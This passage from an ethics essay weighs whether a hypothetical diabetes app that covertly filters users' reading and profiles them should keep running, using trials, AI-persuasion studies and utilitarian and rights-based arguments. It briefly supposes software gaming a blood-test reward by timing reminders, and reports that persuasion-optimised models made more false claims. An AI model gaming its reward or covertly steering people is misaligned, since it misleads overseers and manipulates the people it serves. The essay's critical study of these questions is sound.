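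The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, which Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) reports as a 12 per cent reduction. But the 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of ratios compatible with the data, ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so interval cancers could have fallen by as much as 35 per cent or risen by as much as 18 per cent. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20 per cent worse, and it did so while reducing the radiologists' workload. That finding is useful, but it doesn't establish that AI prevented any interval cancers.

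All three systems advise clinicians, which they can do without misleading patients or steering what they read. Their successes therefore support the claim that health AI can work, but not the use of Charlie's filter. If anything, they suggest that developers can find substantial benefits without questionable methods.

### Weaker evidence of success

A before-and-after comparison follows the same people without a control group, so it attributes any change to the system. People often sign up for a health app when their condition is at its worst, and some of them would have improved anyway. Others may get a new drug in the same year. Suppose 60 per cent of users had their blood sugar under control when they joined and 68 per cent did a year later. If the figure for similar people who never joined rose from 60 to 66 per cent over the same year, Charlie accounts for only 2 of the 8 percentage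 points of improvement.

A proxy measure stands in for the outcome people care about, as blood sugar does for blindness, amputation and death. Proxies change sooner than the outcome and are easier to measure, but different proxies can give different answers. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a systematic review, covers a 2025 trial in which Mathioudakis and colleagues referred 183 adults to an automated diabetes prevention programme and 185 to one with human coaches. *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* reports that the automated programme offered personal recommendations, educational material and push notifications. These are much like the less controversial parts of Charlie.

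After a year, the app and human coaching had done equally well on long-term blood sugar. Among people who started in the prediabetic range, 26.9 per cent in each group had lowered it by at least 0.2 percentage points. App users reached 210 minutes of physical activity a week, compared with 174 in the coached group. But 20.0 per cent of the coached group lost at least 5 per cent of their weight, compared with 16.9 per cent of the app group. After seeing these results, an operator could choose a measure that made the app look better than human coaching, or a rival could choose one that made it look worse. Everyone in the trial got one programme or the other, so it can't show how many people would have improved with neither.

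Some proxies are several steps away from health. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* summarises a study in which Manz and colleagues used machine learning to decide when to nudge clinicians to talk with patients about serious illness. The share of documented conversations rose from 3.4 to 13.5 per cent. That is a large effect for a nudge, but a documented conversation does not necessarily leave the patient better off.

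Evidence is weakest when a system's operator measures its success. National Charlie's operator would own the sensors, choose the measure and decide who counts as a user, and it would profit from a good result. The results could be wrong even if the operator is honest. If the software is rewarded based on the average of recorded blood tests, it can raise its score without making anyone healthier by sending reminders to test at hours when people's blood sugar is usually low.

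Dropouts are another source of error. Of the 183 adults referred to the automated diabetes programme, 117 completed it, so a report on those who finished would omit more than a third of the group, and the people omitted probably differ from those who stayed. Self-report is a further problem. *Evidence and Future Directions for Pediatric Health Care Chatbots*, another review, found that most reported improvements in behaviour were based on people's accounts, often those of the children's carers, with no long-term objective check. The surveys that Charlie's developers cited have the same weakness.

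### Groups that an average hides

In the electrocardiogram trial, deaths fell mainly among patients whose recordings the software had classed as high-risk. Their hazard of death, a measure of how quickly deaths occur, was 31 per cent lower than that of similar patients in the control group. A hospital with mostly low-risk patients should therefore expect a much smaller reduction than the trial's average of 7 deaths per 1,000.

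National Charlie prevents an average of 20 deaths a year per 100,000 users. Suppose that 1 million of its 5 million users belong to minority groups and that 50 of the 1,000 prevented deaths are among them. Charlie would then prevent 5 deaths per 100,000 minority users and about 24 per 100,000 other users. The total of 10,000 QALYs would still be correct, but the people most likely to have the disease would benefit about a fifth as much as other users.

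The added benefit can also be uneven. The filter restricts what 500,000 users can read. If the deaths it prevents are spread across those users, the developers can argue that the people who lose information also gain health. If it mostly prevents deaths among the easily persuaded, while the rest lose information without any health benefit, that defence covers only some of the people affected. A total of 200 deaths prevented is consistent with either case.

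### What persuasion achieves

The filter, the ranking and the personalised steering all work through what users read. Their benefit therefore depends on how much reading changes what people do about their health, and on how much larger that effect is with hidden methods than with open ones.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, ran a trial that comes close to this comparison. They recruited 915 American adults aged 45 to 75 who had never had colorectal cancer screening, and assigned them at random to four groups:

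- One group read a short story that had nothing to do with screening.
- Another read patient information written by experts.
- Another read a single message from GPT-4.1, a language model made by OpenAI, tailored to details such as the reader's age and gender.
- The last group talked with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that imitated motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people put their own reasons for change into words.

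Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be screened within a year. The single message raised the intention to take a stool test by 12.9 points and the chatbot by 13.8. The expert text, which was ordinary patient information, raised it by 7.5 points, more than half as much as either AI format. Neither AI format raised the intention to have a colonoscopy more than the expert text did.

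The AI messages do not seem to have been deceptive. Two clinicians each checked 50 messages and judged all of them accurate and appropriate, and people in the chatbot group knew they were talking to an AI. In an exploratory analysis, the chatbot worked better among people with less trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. This is some reason to think an open conversation might reach the distrustful users for whom Charlie's developers built the filter.

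The trial measured whether participants intended to be screened, and nobody checked whether they were. The gap between intention and action may be large. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade British adults to support real petitions and sign them. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But across the 15 versions of the AI in the first experiment, those that changed opinions most were no better than the others at getting signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05, close to zero.

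The same experiments are relevant to the filter's premise that people will test their blood if the right articles shape their beliefs. Information was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to act. It raised petition signatures by 16.2 points, while helping people plan when and how they would act raised them by 21.2. These figures may not apply to managing diabetes, which takes years rather than the minute needed to sign a petition. But if health behaviour works similarly, Charlie could improve a user's health more by openly helping her plan her evening test than by choosing her reading for her.

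Where researchers have measured health behaviour itself, the results are mixed. In one trial in the review of paediatric chatbots, a chatbot raised the rate of confirmed or scheduled HPV vaccinations to 3.85 times the rate under usual care. Another chatbot in the review, which promoted HIV-preventing medicine to adolescents, led to fewer appointments and less uptake than outreach by their peers.

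### Does better persuasion require worse methods?

Estimates of how persuasive AI is have risen quickly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. The standardised difference was 0.02, and even 0.2 is usually considered small. Results varied considerably between the studies, though, and many used models as old as GPT-3.

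Later experiments with newer models gave a different result. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI changed people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. It also raised more than three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, so it seems to have come from how much information the AI could supply. This is encouraging for an open version of Charlie, since giving people a lot of relevant information is compatible with respecting their judgement.

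Earlier work by some of the same researchers, however, found a problem with relying on information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 models, then checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made. Methods that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to persuade with facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

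The evidence suggests that the falsehoods weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers instructed one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. Across all conditions, after controlling for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion. The errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims at once.

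A developer who rewards software like Charlie for changing minds may get false health claims without asking for them. But checking the claims and removing the false ones might make it only slightly less persuasive. Personalisation also appears to matter little, since it added 0.43 percentage points on average to an effect of around 9 points. If that ratio held for health advice, Charlie could stop building profiles from forum posts and keep about 95 per cent of its persuasive effect. The ratio might be higher or lower for an app that has followed someone's blood sugar for years, because the models studied had only a short conversation and a few facts about each person.

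These experiments make it doubtful that a health app needs deception or intimate profiles to be persuasive. But none of them tested the filter's method of keeping true reports from people, so they don't show how much an app gains by suppressing contrary evidence.

### What happens when people are told?

Disclosure is the mildest change a company could make to Charlie, and how much it would reduce the health benefit depends on what the company discloses. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies. An AI wrote every message, but some people were told that the author was an expert AI model, some were told that it was a human expert, and some saw no label. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 percentage points on average, with no significant difference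 between the groups. Most people believed the labels, so a failure to notice them doesn't fully explain the result. Older participants reacted somewhat worse to an AI label than to a human one, which could matter for a diabetes app.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a more revealing kind of disclosure. In the study, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent label about AI, and a third also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

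| What people saw | Average change in opinion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| An AI label | 13.1 |
| An AI label and the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label probably did nothing because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98 per cent of every group, including the one without a label, recognised this. Learning the chatbot's purpose halved its effect. People who learned the purpose also found the conversation more manipulative and the campaign's methods less acceptable.

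By analogy, Charlie could probably post a notice saying "this forum uses AI" without weakening the filter, but users would learn very little from it. They would learn what they want to know from a notice saying "we show you fewer reports of scientific disagreement because we predict that you will skip blood tests", but the filter could then lose much of its effect.

The loss may be smaller in a health app. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, and much of the reaction may have been to the order to conceal. A company that had stopped concealing anything would have no such order to disclose. Earlier research they cite suggests that disclosure changes little when people can already see that someone is trying to persuade them, and users of a diabetes app know why it sends reminders. Charlie's users also want to control their blood sugar, whereas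 the people in the experiment had no reason to share the campaign's goal.

Telling users about a default may reduce its effect even less. Knowing that the developers chose to show a ready-made dose doesn't make it easier for a user to calculate her own. But experiments on argument can't confirm this, because defaults don't work by persuasion.

### When asking has a cost

The experiments above paid people to take part, so they could not measure how many would otherwise have ignored a disclosed persuader. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge this limit. If an app explains its methods before each conversation, some users might leave when they see the explanation.

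Giving people control may not make up for the loss. In *Vibe Interventions*, Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026) let 300 people choose persuasive features, such as reminders and activity feedback, for an app meant to help them walk more, eat better or cut their screen time. AI then built the app for four of the five groups, and the fifth got a standard one. People whose apps also drew on their interests felt more strongly that the app was theirs. But none of the AI-built versions beat the standard app on the outcomes the researchers had specified in advance. All the outcomes were self-reports from a single session, so a longer study might find a benefit. For now, we can't assume that users of an open version of Charlie would be more motivated because they chose their own settings.

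Asking for consent to use records creates a different problem, because the people who refuse may be unlike those who agree. Suppose that 80 per cent of Charlie's users share their readings, and 2 per cent of them have a dangerous drop in blood sugar each month. Among the 20 per cent who refuse, 6 per cent do, perhaps because they eat less regularly. The rate for all users is 2.8 per cent, but the developers see only 2 per cent. They would underestimate the danger by more than a quarter, and might set doses too high for the people who refused.

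If minority users refused more often than others, asking for consent could also undo some of the progress that better data had brought them. This is a serious argument for collecting records widely, but a weaker one for collecting them secretly, because developers can reduce the bias in other ways. They can explain the purpose, store less data, or pay a small random sample of refusers to share readings for a month and use those readings to correct the estimate. Each of these costs money, and the last works only if enough of the people in the sample accept. Some error would remain, and any estimate of the open version's benefit should include it.

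### How the answer moves for National Charlie

The figure of 800 deaths prevented by the open version is invented, but the disclosure experiment suggests one way to arrive at it. Suppose the dose calculator accounts for 600 of the 1,000 deaths prevented, and persuasion of all kinds for 400. If disclosure halved the effect of persuasion, the open version would prevent 800 deaths. If persuasion accounted for all 1,000, the open version would prevent 500. If persuasion accounted for just 20, because most users needed a correct dose more than persuasion, the open version would prevent 990.

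| Share of the benefit that the open version keeps | Deaths it prevents | Deaths the questionable methods add to this | Added QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 80% | 800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 99% | 990 | 10 | 100 |

The total is 10,000 QALYs in every row, so knowing that Charlie saves 1,000 lives a year isn't enough to tell which row describes it. But removing the methods would lose fifty times as much health in the first row as in the last. If the filter alone produced the added benefit, it would restrict the reading of 1,000 people for each death it prevents per year in the first row, 2,500 in the second, and 50,000 in the third.

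The added benefit could even be negative. If the filter kept enough users from hearing of a treatment that would suit them better, the open version would prevent more than 1,000 deaths. More people would then die with the questionable methods than without them, even before counting the users who would leave if they found out.

The company also can't give each method its own share of the 200 deaths. Suppose the filter prevents 60 deaths and uses profiles built from forum posts to decide whom to filter. Switching off either the filter or the profiles would lead to 60 more deaths, because the filter doesn't work without the profiles. Switching off both would also lead to 60 more deaths, not 120. If the company studied each function separately and added up the results, it would overestimate how many more people would die without them.

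The loss can also be delayed. If Charlie stopped experimenting tomorrow, it could still use what earlier experiments had shown about treatment plans, so this year's users would lose very little. The loss would fall on later patients, who would miss the improvements that further experiments would have produced. Running the same experiments with volunteers would avoid much of this loss.

The developers would find it very hard to check the figure of 200 directly. Suppose all 200 prevented deaths are among the 500,000 users whose information Charlie filters, and that 1 per cent of them would otherwise die each year. The filter then lowers their annual death rate from 1 per cent to 0.96 per cent. A one-year trial would need about 950,000 people in each of two groups to have the customary four-in-five chance of detecting a difference this small. If the company split its 500,000 filtered users in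 half, it would have to run the trial for about four years to have the same chance.

A trial of whether users get their blood tests on time is much easier. With the rates from the earlier example, 70 per cent after a lifestyle article and 62 per cent after one about scientific disagreement, it would need about 550 people in each group. The company will therefore know how the filter affects blood testing long before it knows how the filter affects deaths. Until then, its claim to prevent 200 deaths would rest on a model that converts extra tests into lives saved. If each extra test did half as much good as assumed, the filter would prevent only 100 deaths.

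## Would a utilitarian keep the system running?

Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one expected to produce the most well-being, with everyone's well-being counting equally. They have no objection in principle to hiding an article from a patient or enrolling her in an experiment without her knowledge, because they judge these acts only by whether people's lives go better as a result.

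The simplest case for leaving National Charlie alone is that it adds 10,000 QALYs a year. If it closed without a replacement, 1,000 more people would die each year, whereas the 500,000 users who read filtered evidence do not notice that they are missing anything.

Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson (2020) set out the premises behind this case in *Utilitarianism and the pandemic*, which is about COVID-19. They argue that societies should know what they give up when they depart from utilitarianism, not that policy should be purely utilitarian. On the utilitarian view they describe, liberty and rights matter only so far as they secure well-being. If a compulsory contact-tracing app prevented more infections than a voluntary one, a utilitarian would favour compulsion. It also makes no difference on this view whether a bad outcome comes from an act or an omission. A utilitarian would hold a regulator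 who closed Charlie, foreseeing 1,000 deaths, responsible for them even if she only meant to protect the users.

But the same premises also weaken the company's case. If failing to do better is as bad as doing harm, the full system has to beat every other option, not just closure. One of those options is the open version, which keeps 8,000 of the 10,000 QALYs on the middle estimate used earlier, so the hidden methods add only 2,000. They also cost money. Savulescu and colleagues point out that even a worthwhile lockdown might save fewer years of life than spending the same sum on malaria. Similarly, if the budget for profiling and filtering users would add more than 2,000 QALYs when spent on free test strips or nurses, a utilitarian would spend it on those.

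### What being misled costs the user

QALYs measure health, but utilitarians care about well-being, which may include more than health. Whether an unnoticed filter can make someone worse off depends on what well-being is. Hedonists think that only experiences count, so on their view a user who never finds out about the filter and feels no different has lost nothing. Many people find this hard to accept. Savulescu and colleagues describe a partner's deception and state surveillance that are so skilful that the victim never notices. Because both seem bad for the victim anyway, Savulescu and colleagues adopt a wider conception of well-being, but they do not say how much weight to give these unnoticed harms.

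One way around this gap is to calculate how bad being misled would have to be to change the answer. The full 10,000 QALYs, spread over the 500,000 misled users, come to 0.02 each, or about 7 days of full health. So if reading filtered evidence for a year is as bad for the average misled user as losing a week of healthy life, it cancels the whole benefit of keeping Charlie running. The full system's advantage over the open version is only 2,000 QALYs, which is 0.004 per misled user, or about 35 hours of full health.

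A week of good health seems a lot to give up to avoid a few missing articles, but 35 hours a year is harder to dismiss. Many users would still refuse to give up that much for an app that hides nothing from them, since they installed Charlie for their health. But only the average matters, and a minority with strong feelings can move it. If 50,000 of the misled users would each give up about two weeks, that would be enough, even if the other 450,000 would give up nothing. Researchers could survey the misled users, but only after explaining what the filter does.

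These calculations leave out any harm from the experiments or from the profiles built from forum posts, so they favor the company. They also assume that many small losses can add up to outweigh a few deaths, which many philosophers deny.

### Mill's reasons for liberty

Mill, a utilitarian, wrote the best-known defence of liberty against well-meant interference, *On Liberty* (1859). He based his argument on utility rather than abstract right, and his broad sense of utility included people's lasting interest in developing their abilities. His reasons are predictions about what happens when some people manage the lives of others, so a utilitarian should take them into account.

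One reason is that people usually know their own circumstances better than anyone else, and care more about how things turn out. Those who interfere have to rely on generalisations, which may be false or may not fit the case. Charlie weakens this argument in one respect, because it has better data on a user's blood sugar than she does. But suppose she is 78, looks after her grandson in the afternoons, and would rather let her blood sugar run a little high than risk a sudden drop while she is alone with him. That may be a sensible choice, but the software records it as a failure to follow advice.

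Mill also argued that a suppressed opinion may be true, or may contain the part of the truth that the accepted opinion lacks. In a health app, suppressing such an opinion can be dangerous. Suppose specialists disagree about how far frail older patients should lower their blood sugar, and Charlie's built-in advice is wrong. The filter would hide warnings about that advice from the users it has classed as high-risk, so they would have less reason to question it. Charlie would also repeat the same mistake with everyone, whereas different doctors' mistakes would vary. If such an error took a month of healthy life from each of the 500,000 filtered users, the total loss would be about 40,000 QALYs. A yearly chance of just 5 per cent that the filter would let such an error through would cancel the 2,000 QALYs that the hidden methods add.

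Mill thought that even when a suppressed opinion is false, people who never hear their beliefs challenged end up holding them by rote. He compared judgement to a muscle that grows stronger with use. A user who has seen only settled science on Charlie's forum has had no practice in judging disputed claims, and may be easily fooled by someone selling miracle cures elsewhere.

These arguments set up a presumption that evidence could overturn. A utilitarian would have to relax it if careful studies showed that the filter rarely hid anything important, that users judged health claims as well as before, and that most of them approved of the filter once they understood it. Nobody has done such studies for Charlie, and Mill's case for liberty is strongest when they are missing.

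### What exposure could cost

In the Princeton story, the methods became public and users were angry. Some people who feel deceived by a health app will stop using it, and some may also avoid doctors. Suppose exposure led 100,000 people to avoid care, and each lost 0.2 QALY, or about 73 days of full health. The total loss would be 20,000 QALYs, twice what the full system adds in a year.

Exposure may never happen, so a utilitarian multiplies the loss it would cause by its probability. At a yearly chance of 10 per cent, the expected loss is 2,000 QALYs a year, which cancels the benefit the hidden methods add over the open version. The chance would have to be 50 per cent to cancel the system's whole benefit compared with closure. The table also gives the break-even points for the other estimates of how much benefit the open version would keep.

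| Alternative to the full system | QALYs a year the full system adds to it | Loss per misled user that would cancel them | Yearly chance of exposure that would cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure, with no replacement | 10,000 | 0.02 QALY (about 7 days) | 50% |
| Open version that keeps 50% of the benefit | 5,000 | 0.01 QALY (under 4 days) | 25% |
| Open version that keeps 80% | 2,000 | 0.004 QALY (about 35 hours) | 10% |
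| Open version that keeps 99% | 100 | 0.0002 QALY (under 2 hours) | 0.5% |

The exposure column rests on the assumptions that the loss happens once, is the same size whenever the news breaks, and would not have happened under the alternative. It also rests on the assumptions that the hidden methods deliver their full yearly gain until the news breaks, and that a small chance of a large loss counts the same as a certain loss of the same expected size. The number of people who leave affects the results most. If it were 50,000, the break-even chance against the middle version of the open system would double to 20 per cent, and if it were 300,000, it would fall to about 3 per cent.

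A secret with a 10 per cent chance of exposure each year lasts ten years on average. In that time the hidden methods would add 20,000 QALYs, and exposure would then destroy as many. A company would not have to be very careless to face that level of risk. If 50 employees know about the filter, and each has a one in 500 chance of telling a journalist in any given year, the chance that at least one talks is nearly 10 per cent. This estimate excludes exposure through hackers, lawsuits, regulators and users who compare screens.

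Switching the filter off wouldn't eliminate the risk of exposure, because last year's records would still show what the company did. Stopping would only avoid the extra risk and anger that another year of filtering would bring. The risk of exposure is therefore a stronger argument against starting a hidden programme than against continuing one that has already run for years.

### Two deceptions that came out

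Researchers have tried to measure what happened after the public learned of two real medical deceptions. In July 2011, Pakistanis found out that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its hunt for Osama bin Laden. The Taliban used the news to discredit vaccines and the people who gave them.

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, estimated the effect on immunisation. In a summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, they describe using a household survey to compare children born before and after the disclosure. They then checked whether vaccination changed more in districts where Islamist groups had more support, since they reasoned that parents there were more likely to believe the Taliban. Vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 per cent in districts with high support (the 90th percentile) relative to those with low support (the 10th).

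Comparing districts misses any loss of trust that they all shared, so it does not estimate the fall in vaccination across Pakistan. It would also wrongly include the effect of anything else that reduced vaccination in strongly Islamist districts at the same time. The fall was larger for girls than for boys, according to Medical Xpress (2021), so some of those who lost most were children who had deceived nobody and made no decision.

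The other case is the Tuskegee study. From 1932 to 1972, the United States Public Health Service followed hundreds of poor Black men in Alabama, most of whom had syphilis, to see how the disease developed. Its doctors withheld effective treatment, including penicillin once it became standard, and discouraged the men from seeking care elsewhere. They told the men they had "bad blood" and let them believe they were being treated for it. An Associated Press journalist exposed the study in 1972, by which time most of the men had died.

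Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, asked whether the 1972 disclosure of the Tuskegee syphilis study had kept other Black men away from doctors. Among people aged 45 to 74, they simultaneously compared Black men with either white men or Black women, the years after 1972 with the years before, and places nearer Tuskegee with places farther away. If the disclosure had this effect, Black men's use of care should have fallen after 1972 relative to the other groups, and fallen most near Tuskegee.

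The results fitted that pattern. For each standard deviation (a measure of how much distances typically vary) closer to Tuskegee they lived, older Black men had 1.29 fewer routine contacts with doctors a year relative to white men and 0.97 fewer relative to Black women, a drop of 20 to 30 per cent from their earlier average. Their death rate rose by about 3.5 per cent relative to white men and 7 per cent relative to Black women. Alsan and Wanamaker calculated that the disclosure had cut Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.4 years, about 35 per cent of the gap between Black and white men in 1980.

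Others doubt that the disclosure caused all this. The Incidental Economist's *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* objects that a circle around Tuskegee covers almost exactly the Deep South, where Black patients could have been worse off for many other reasons. Alsan and Wanamaker had tried to rule this out by repeating their analysis with other places in place of Tuskegee. The effect for Tuskegee was larger than for 92 to 98 per cent of them. But their evidence on trust came from a 1998 survey, which can't show that the mistrust began in 1972.

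The economist Robert Kaestner made the most serious challenge in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment* (2024). He re-examined the data and concluded that the original analysis relied on unsupported assumptions and faulty methods, and gave no credible evidence that the experiment had raised Black men's mortality. He accepts that the experiment could plausibly have created mistrust. Because the figure of 1.4 years is disputed, it should not be used in calculations about Charlie.

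### How far the two cases carry over

Neither programme was meant to help the people it deceived. The CIA wanted to find a fugitive, and the doctors at Tuskegee wanted to watch a disease progress. Charlie's developers want their users to be healthier, and the users can see that the app helps them. Many might forgive a filter meant to improve their health, though they would never forgive one used as cover for espionage. Charlie also has no enemy like the Taliban. In a summary of their research, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021) say that groups who want to spread mistrust can magnify the effect of such an event, so a scandal may do less damage without such groups.

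Vaccines also depend unusually heavily on trust. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann explain that people can hardly learn from their own experience whether a vaccine works, because the immunity of others also protects them. A Charlie user sees her blood sugar after each dose, so she can check part of what the app does, but not its claim that regular testing will save her eyesight in fifteen years. After a scandal she might keep using the dose calculator but ignore the advice that the filter exists to make users accept.

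Other features of Charlie make exposure more dangerous. Its filter targets people predicted to ignore medical advice, so the deceived users include many who may already have doubts about doctors. The disease is also most common among groups with good historical reasons to be suspicious. Diabetics who have never used Charlie could also read about the filter and decide not to see a doctor, just as the Pakistani parents stopped vaccinating their children because of what had happened to strangers.

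The assumed loss of 100,000 people is a fifth of the filtered users, or 2 per cent of all users. Neither study can confirm such a figure for an app, but both give some support to the broader assumption that deception by one programme can reduce the use of others, and the Pakistani evidence is stronger.

### What other companies would learn

If Charlie's filter succeeded, other companies would have a reason to copy it. Suppose ten apps of the same size do so. Six have careful staff and add 2,000 QALYs each. The other four hide the wrong things, or hide whatever hurts sales, and lose 4,000 each. The copies gain 12,000 QALYs and lose 16,000, so even with the 2,000 that Charlie adds, the net loss is 2,000. Charlie's developers could be right about everything in their own app and still leave people worse off by setting the example. This harm arises only if other companies find out about the filter.

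Utilitarians disagree about how to take this into account. Act utilitarians assess each act by its own consequences, including its influence on others. Rule utilitarians follow the rule with the best consequences, even where breaking it would do more good. A rule that lets health companies hide true information whenever they expect this to help would also apply to careless or greedy companies. Savulescu and colleagues similarly argue that powerful people would abuse a principle of giving scarce treatment to those with greater "social worth", and that a utilitarian has to count the likely abuse against it.

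The philosopher R. M. Hare combined the two approaches. He thought people should follow simple rules such as "be honest" in everyday life, because working out the consequences each time is slow and invites error. When they have time and good information, they should think critically and choose whatever act is best. The Benevolence Team might say that it did this, since it had months to plan and more data than any doctor. But Hare's ideal critical thinker, whom he called an archangel, knows every outcome of every option. The team had only a correlation between reading habits and blood tests, and it was judging its own product.

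### Adding the costs together

Together, these harms could outweigh the benefit of the hidden methods even if none reaches its break-even point alone. Suppose that being misled is as bad as losing 0.001 QALY a year, or about nine hours of healthy life, which totals 500 QALYs across all the filtered users. Suppose also that the yearly chance of exposure is 5 per cent, which gives an expected loss of 1,000 QALYs. Each figure is far below break-even, but together they cancel 1,500 of the 2,000 QALYs that the hidden methods add. If those methods turn out to be half as effective as the company believes, the net gain of 500 becomes a net loss of 500. On the same assumptions, the full system would still be about 8,000 QALYs better than closure.

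A utilitarian would therefore keep Charlie running in some form on almost any plausible figures. She would keep the hidden methods only if they added a large benefit, users would hardly mind them, and they were likely to stay secret. The benefit is hard to measure and the costs are no better known, so the lack of data doesn't settle the question either way. She can ask for research, because on the utilitarian view people are responsible for the deaths that result from failing to do it.

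Savulescu and colleagues say that the models and data behind a policy should be openly available for other experts to review. But Charlie's operator can't publish convincing evidence for a secret filter without revealing it.

### Would better secrecy solve the problem?

The argument from exposure has the awkward consequence that spending money on concealment could be a moral improvement. If the main thing wrong with the filter is that people might find out about it, the company can fix that by hiding the filter better. Cutting the yearly chance of exposure from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would reduce the expected loss from 2,000 QALYs to 200.

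Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, because publicity changes an act's consequences. For instance, most people might apply an exception to a moral rule badly if they knew about it. He added that utilitarians should keep this doctrine fairly secret too. Philosophers call the idea "esoteric morality", meaning a morality for insiders.

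Bernard Williams called the result "Government House" utilitarianism, after the official residences of British colonial governors. He pictured an enlightened few who know the true theory and use it to manage everyone else, who live by simpler beliefs that the few find useful. The Benevolence Team fits this picture uncomfortably well, because its members decided which users could cope with hearing that scientists disagree.

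Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010). They think that anyone who judges acts by their consequences has to accept that secrecy sometimes makes an act right. To explain why people recoil from this, they distinguish whether an act is right from whether anyone should praise or recommend it. A general habit of condemning secret exceptions does a great deal of good, so people are right to keep it, even though it will occasionally lead them to condemn an act that was for the best.

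This is logically hard to fault, but it gives the company little help. Sidgwick's boldest claim was about cases where people can reasonably expect perfect secrecy. A doctor alone with a dying patient may sometimes be able to expect that, but a company with 5 million users, a staff, and a computer record of every article it has withheld cannot. Utilitarians can also accept a version of Williams's complaint. People who manage others in secret hear no objections from them, so they find out late, if at all, that they were wrong, and they can come to confuse the public's interest with their own.

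The bioethicist Parker Crutchfield makes a bolder case for secrecy in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (2019). Some philosophers believe that governments should one day use drugs or other biological means to make people behave more morally, with or without their consent. Crutchfield argues that if such a programme should be compulsory, it should also be secret. He regards it as a public health measure and claims that a secret programme would promote liberty, equality and autonomy, as well as utility, better than an open one. A secret programme would not have to force the drug on people who refused it, because they would not know they were being given it.

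This argument compares secret compulsion only with open compulsion, but Charlie's developers could instead offer an open app whose features people can decline. Compared with that, the filter takes a choice away. Secrecy also deprives a programme of useful objections. A person who knows what she is taking can connect it with a new symptom, complain, or stop. If nobody knows, the managers get no such reports and may go on doing harm for years without realising it.

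Ortmann (2025), in *Performative paternalism*, defends some hidden influence on different grounds. His subject is scientific models that change the thing they describe, as when an economist's prediction of a bank run frightens customers into withdrawing their money. Some philosophers have suggested that scientists could use this power deliberately, for example by choosing a model because of how the public will react to it. Ortmann finds four possible wrongs in this, and Charlie's filter arguably commits all of them:

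- The scientists hide what they are doing. They seem to be informing people when they are really steering them. Charlie's forum likewise looks like a collection of research.
- They take on a role that nobody gave them. Charlie's users asked for help with diabetes, and did not appoint anyone to manage their opinions.
- They misrepresent their subject. The filter makes diabetes research look more settled than it is.
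- They impose an outcome that some people would reject. A user may care less about her blood sugar than the team does.

Even so, Ortmann thinks such paternalism can be justified when it is unavoidable. His example is a model of climate change as a "tragedy of the commons", in which every country gains by continuing to pollute whatever the others do. If governments believe the model, they may give up on cooperation and make it come true. Once a model has this effect, scientists can keep using it, say nothing, or replace it with another. Each choice will affect what happens, and they can't ask everyone concerned for consent. He concludes that at least one of these choices must be justified, since scientists have to make one of them.

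Charlie's developers likewise have to rank the forum's articles somehow, but that doesn't excuse hiding how they rank them, which they could easily avoid. Ortmann considers disclosure as a fourth option and replies that it isn't always available, since a short summary for policymakers, for example, may have no room for it. An app has plenty of room. Ortmann traces the main wrong to concealment. He sees little paternalism in a doctor who warns a patient in order to change her habits, because the patient knows what the doctor is trying to do and can make up her own mind.

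## What do rights-based theories object to?

Rights-based theories hold that people have claims on how others treat them, and that breaking such a claim wrongs a person even if she ends up healthier. These theories can therefore object to Charlie's filter even if it saved lives and nobody ever found out about it, a case in which a utilitarian might have no objection. They disagree about what the claims are, so they object to different things about Charlie. How much health, if any, could outweigh a claim is a separate question.

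### Deceived people cannot consent

Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, held that nobody may treat another person merely as a means. The philosopher Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, reads this as a ban on acting towards people in ways they cannot possibly agree to. Applied to deception, the argument runs:

1. It is wrong to act towards a person in a way that she cannot assent to.
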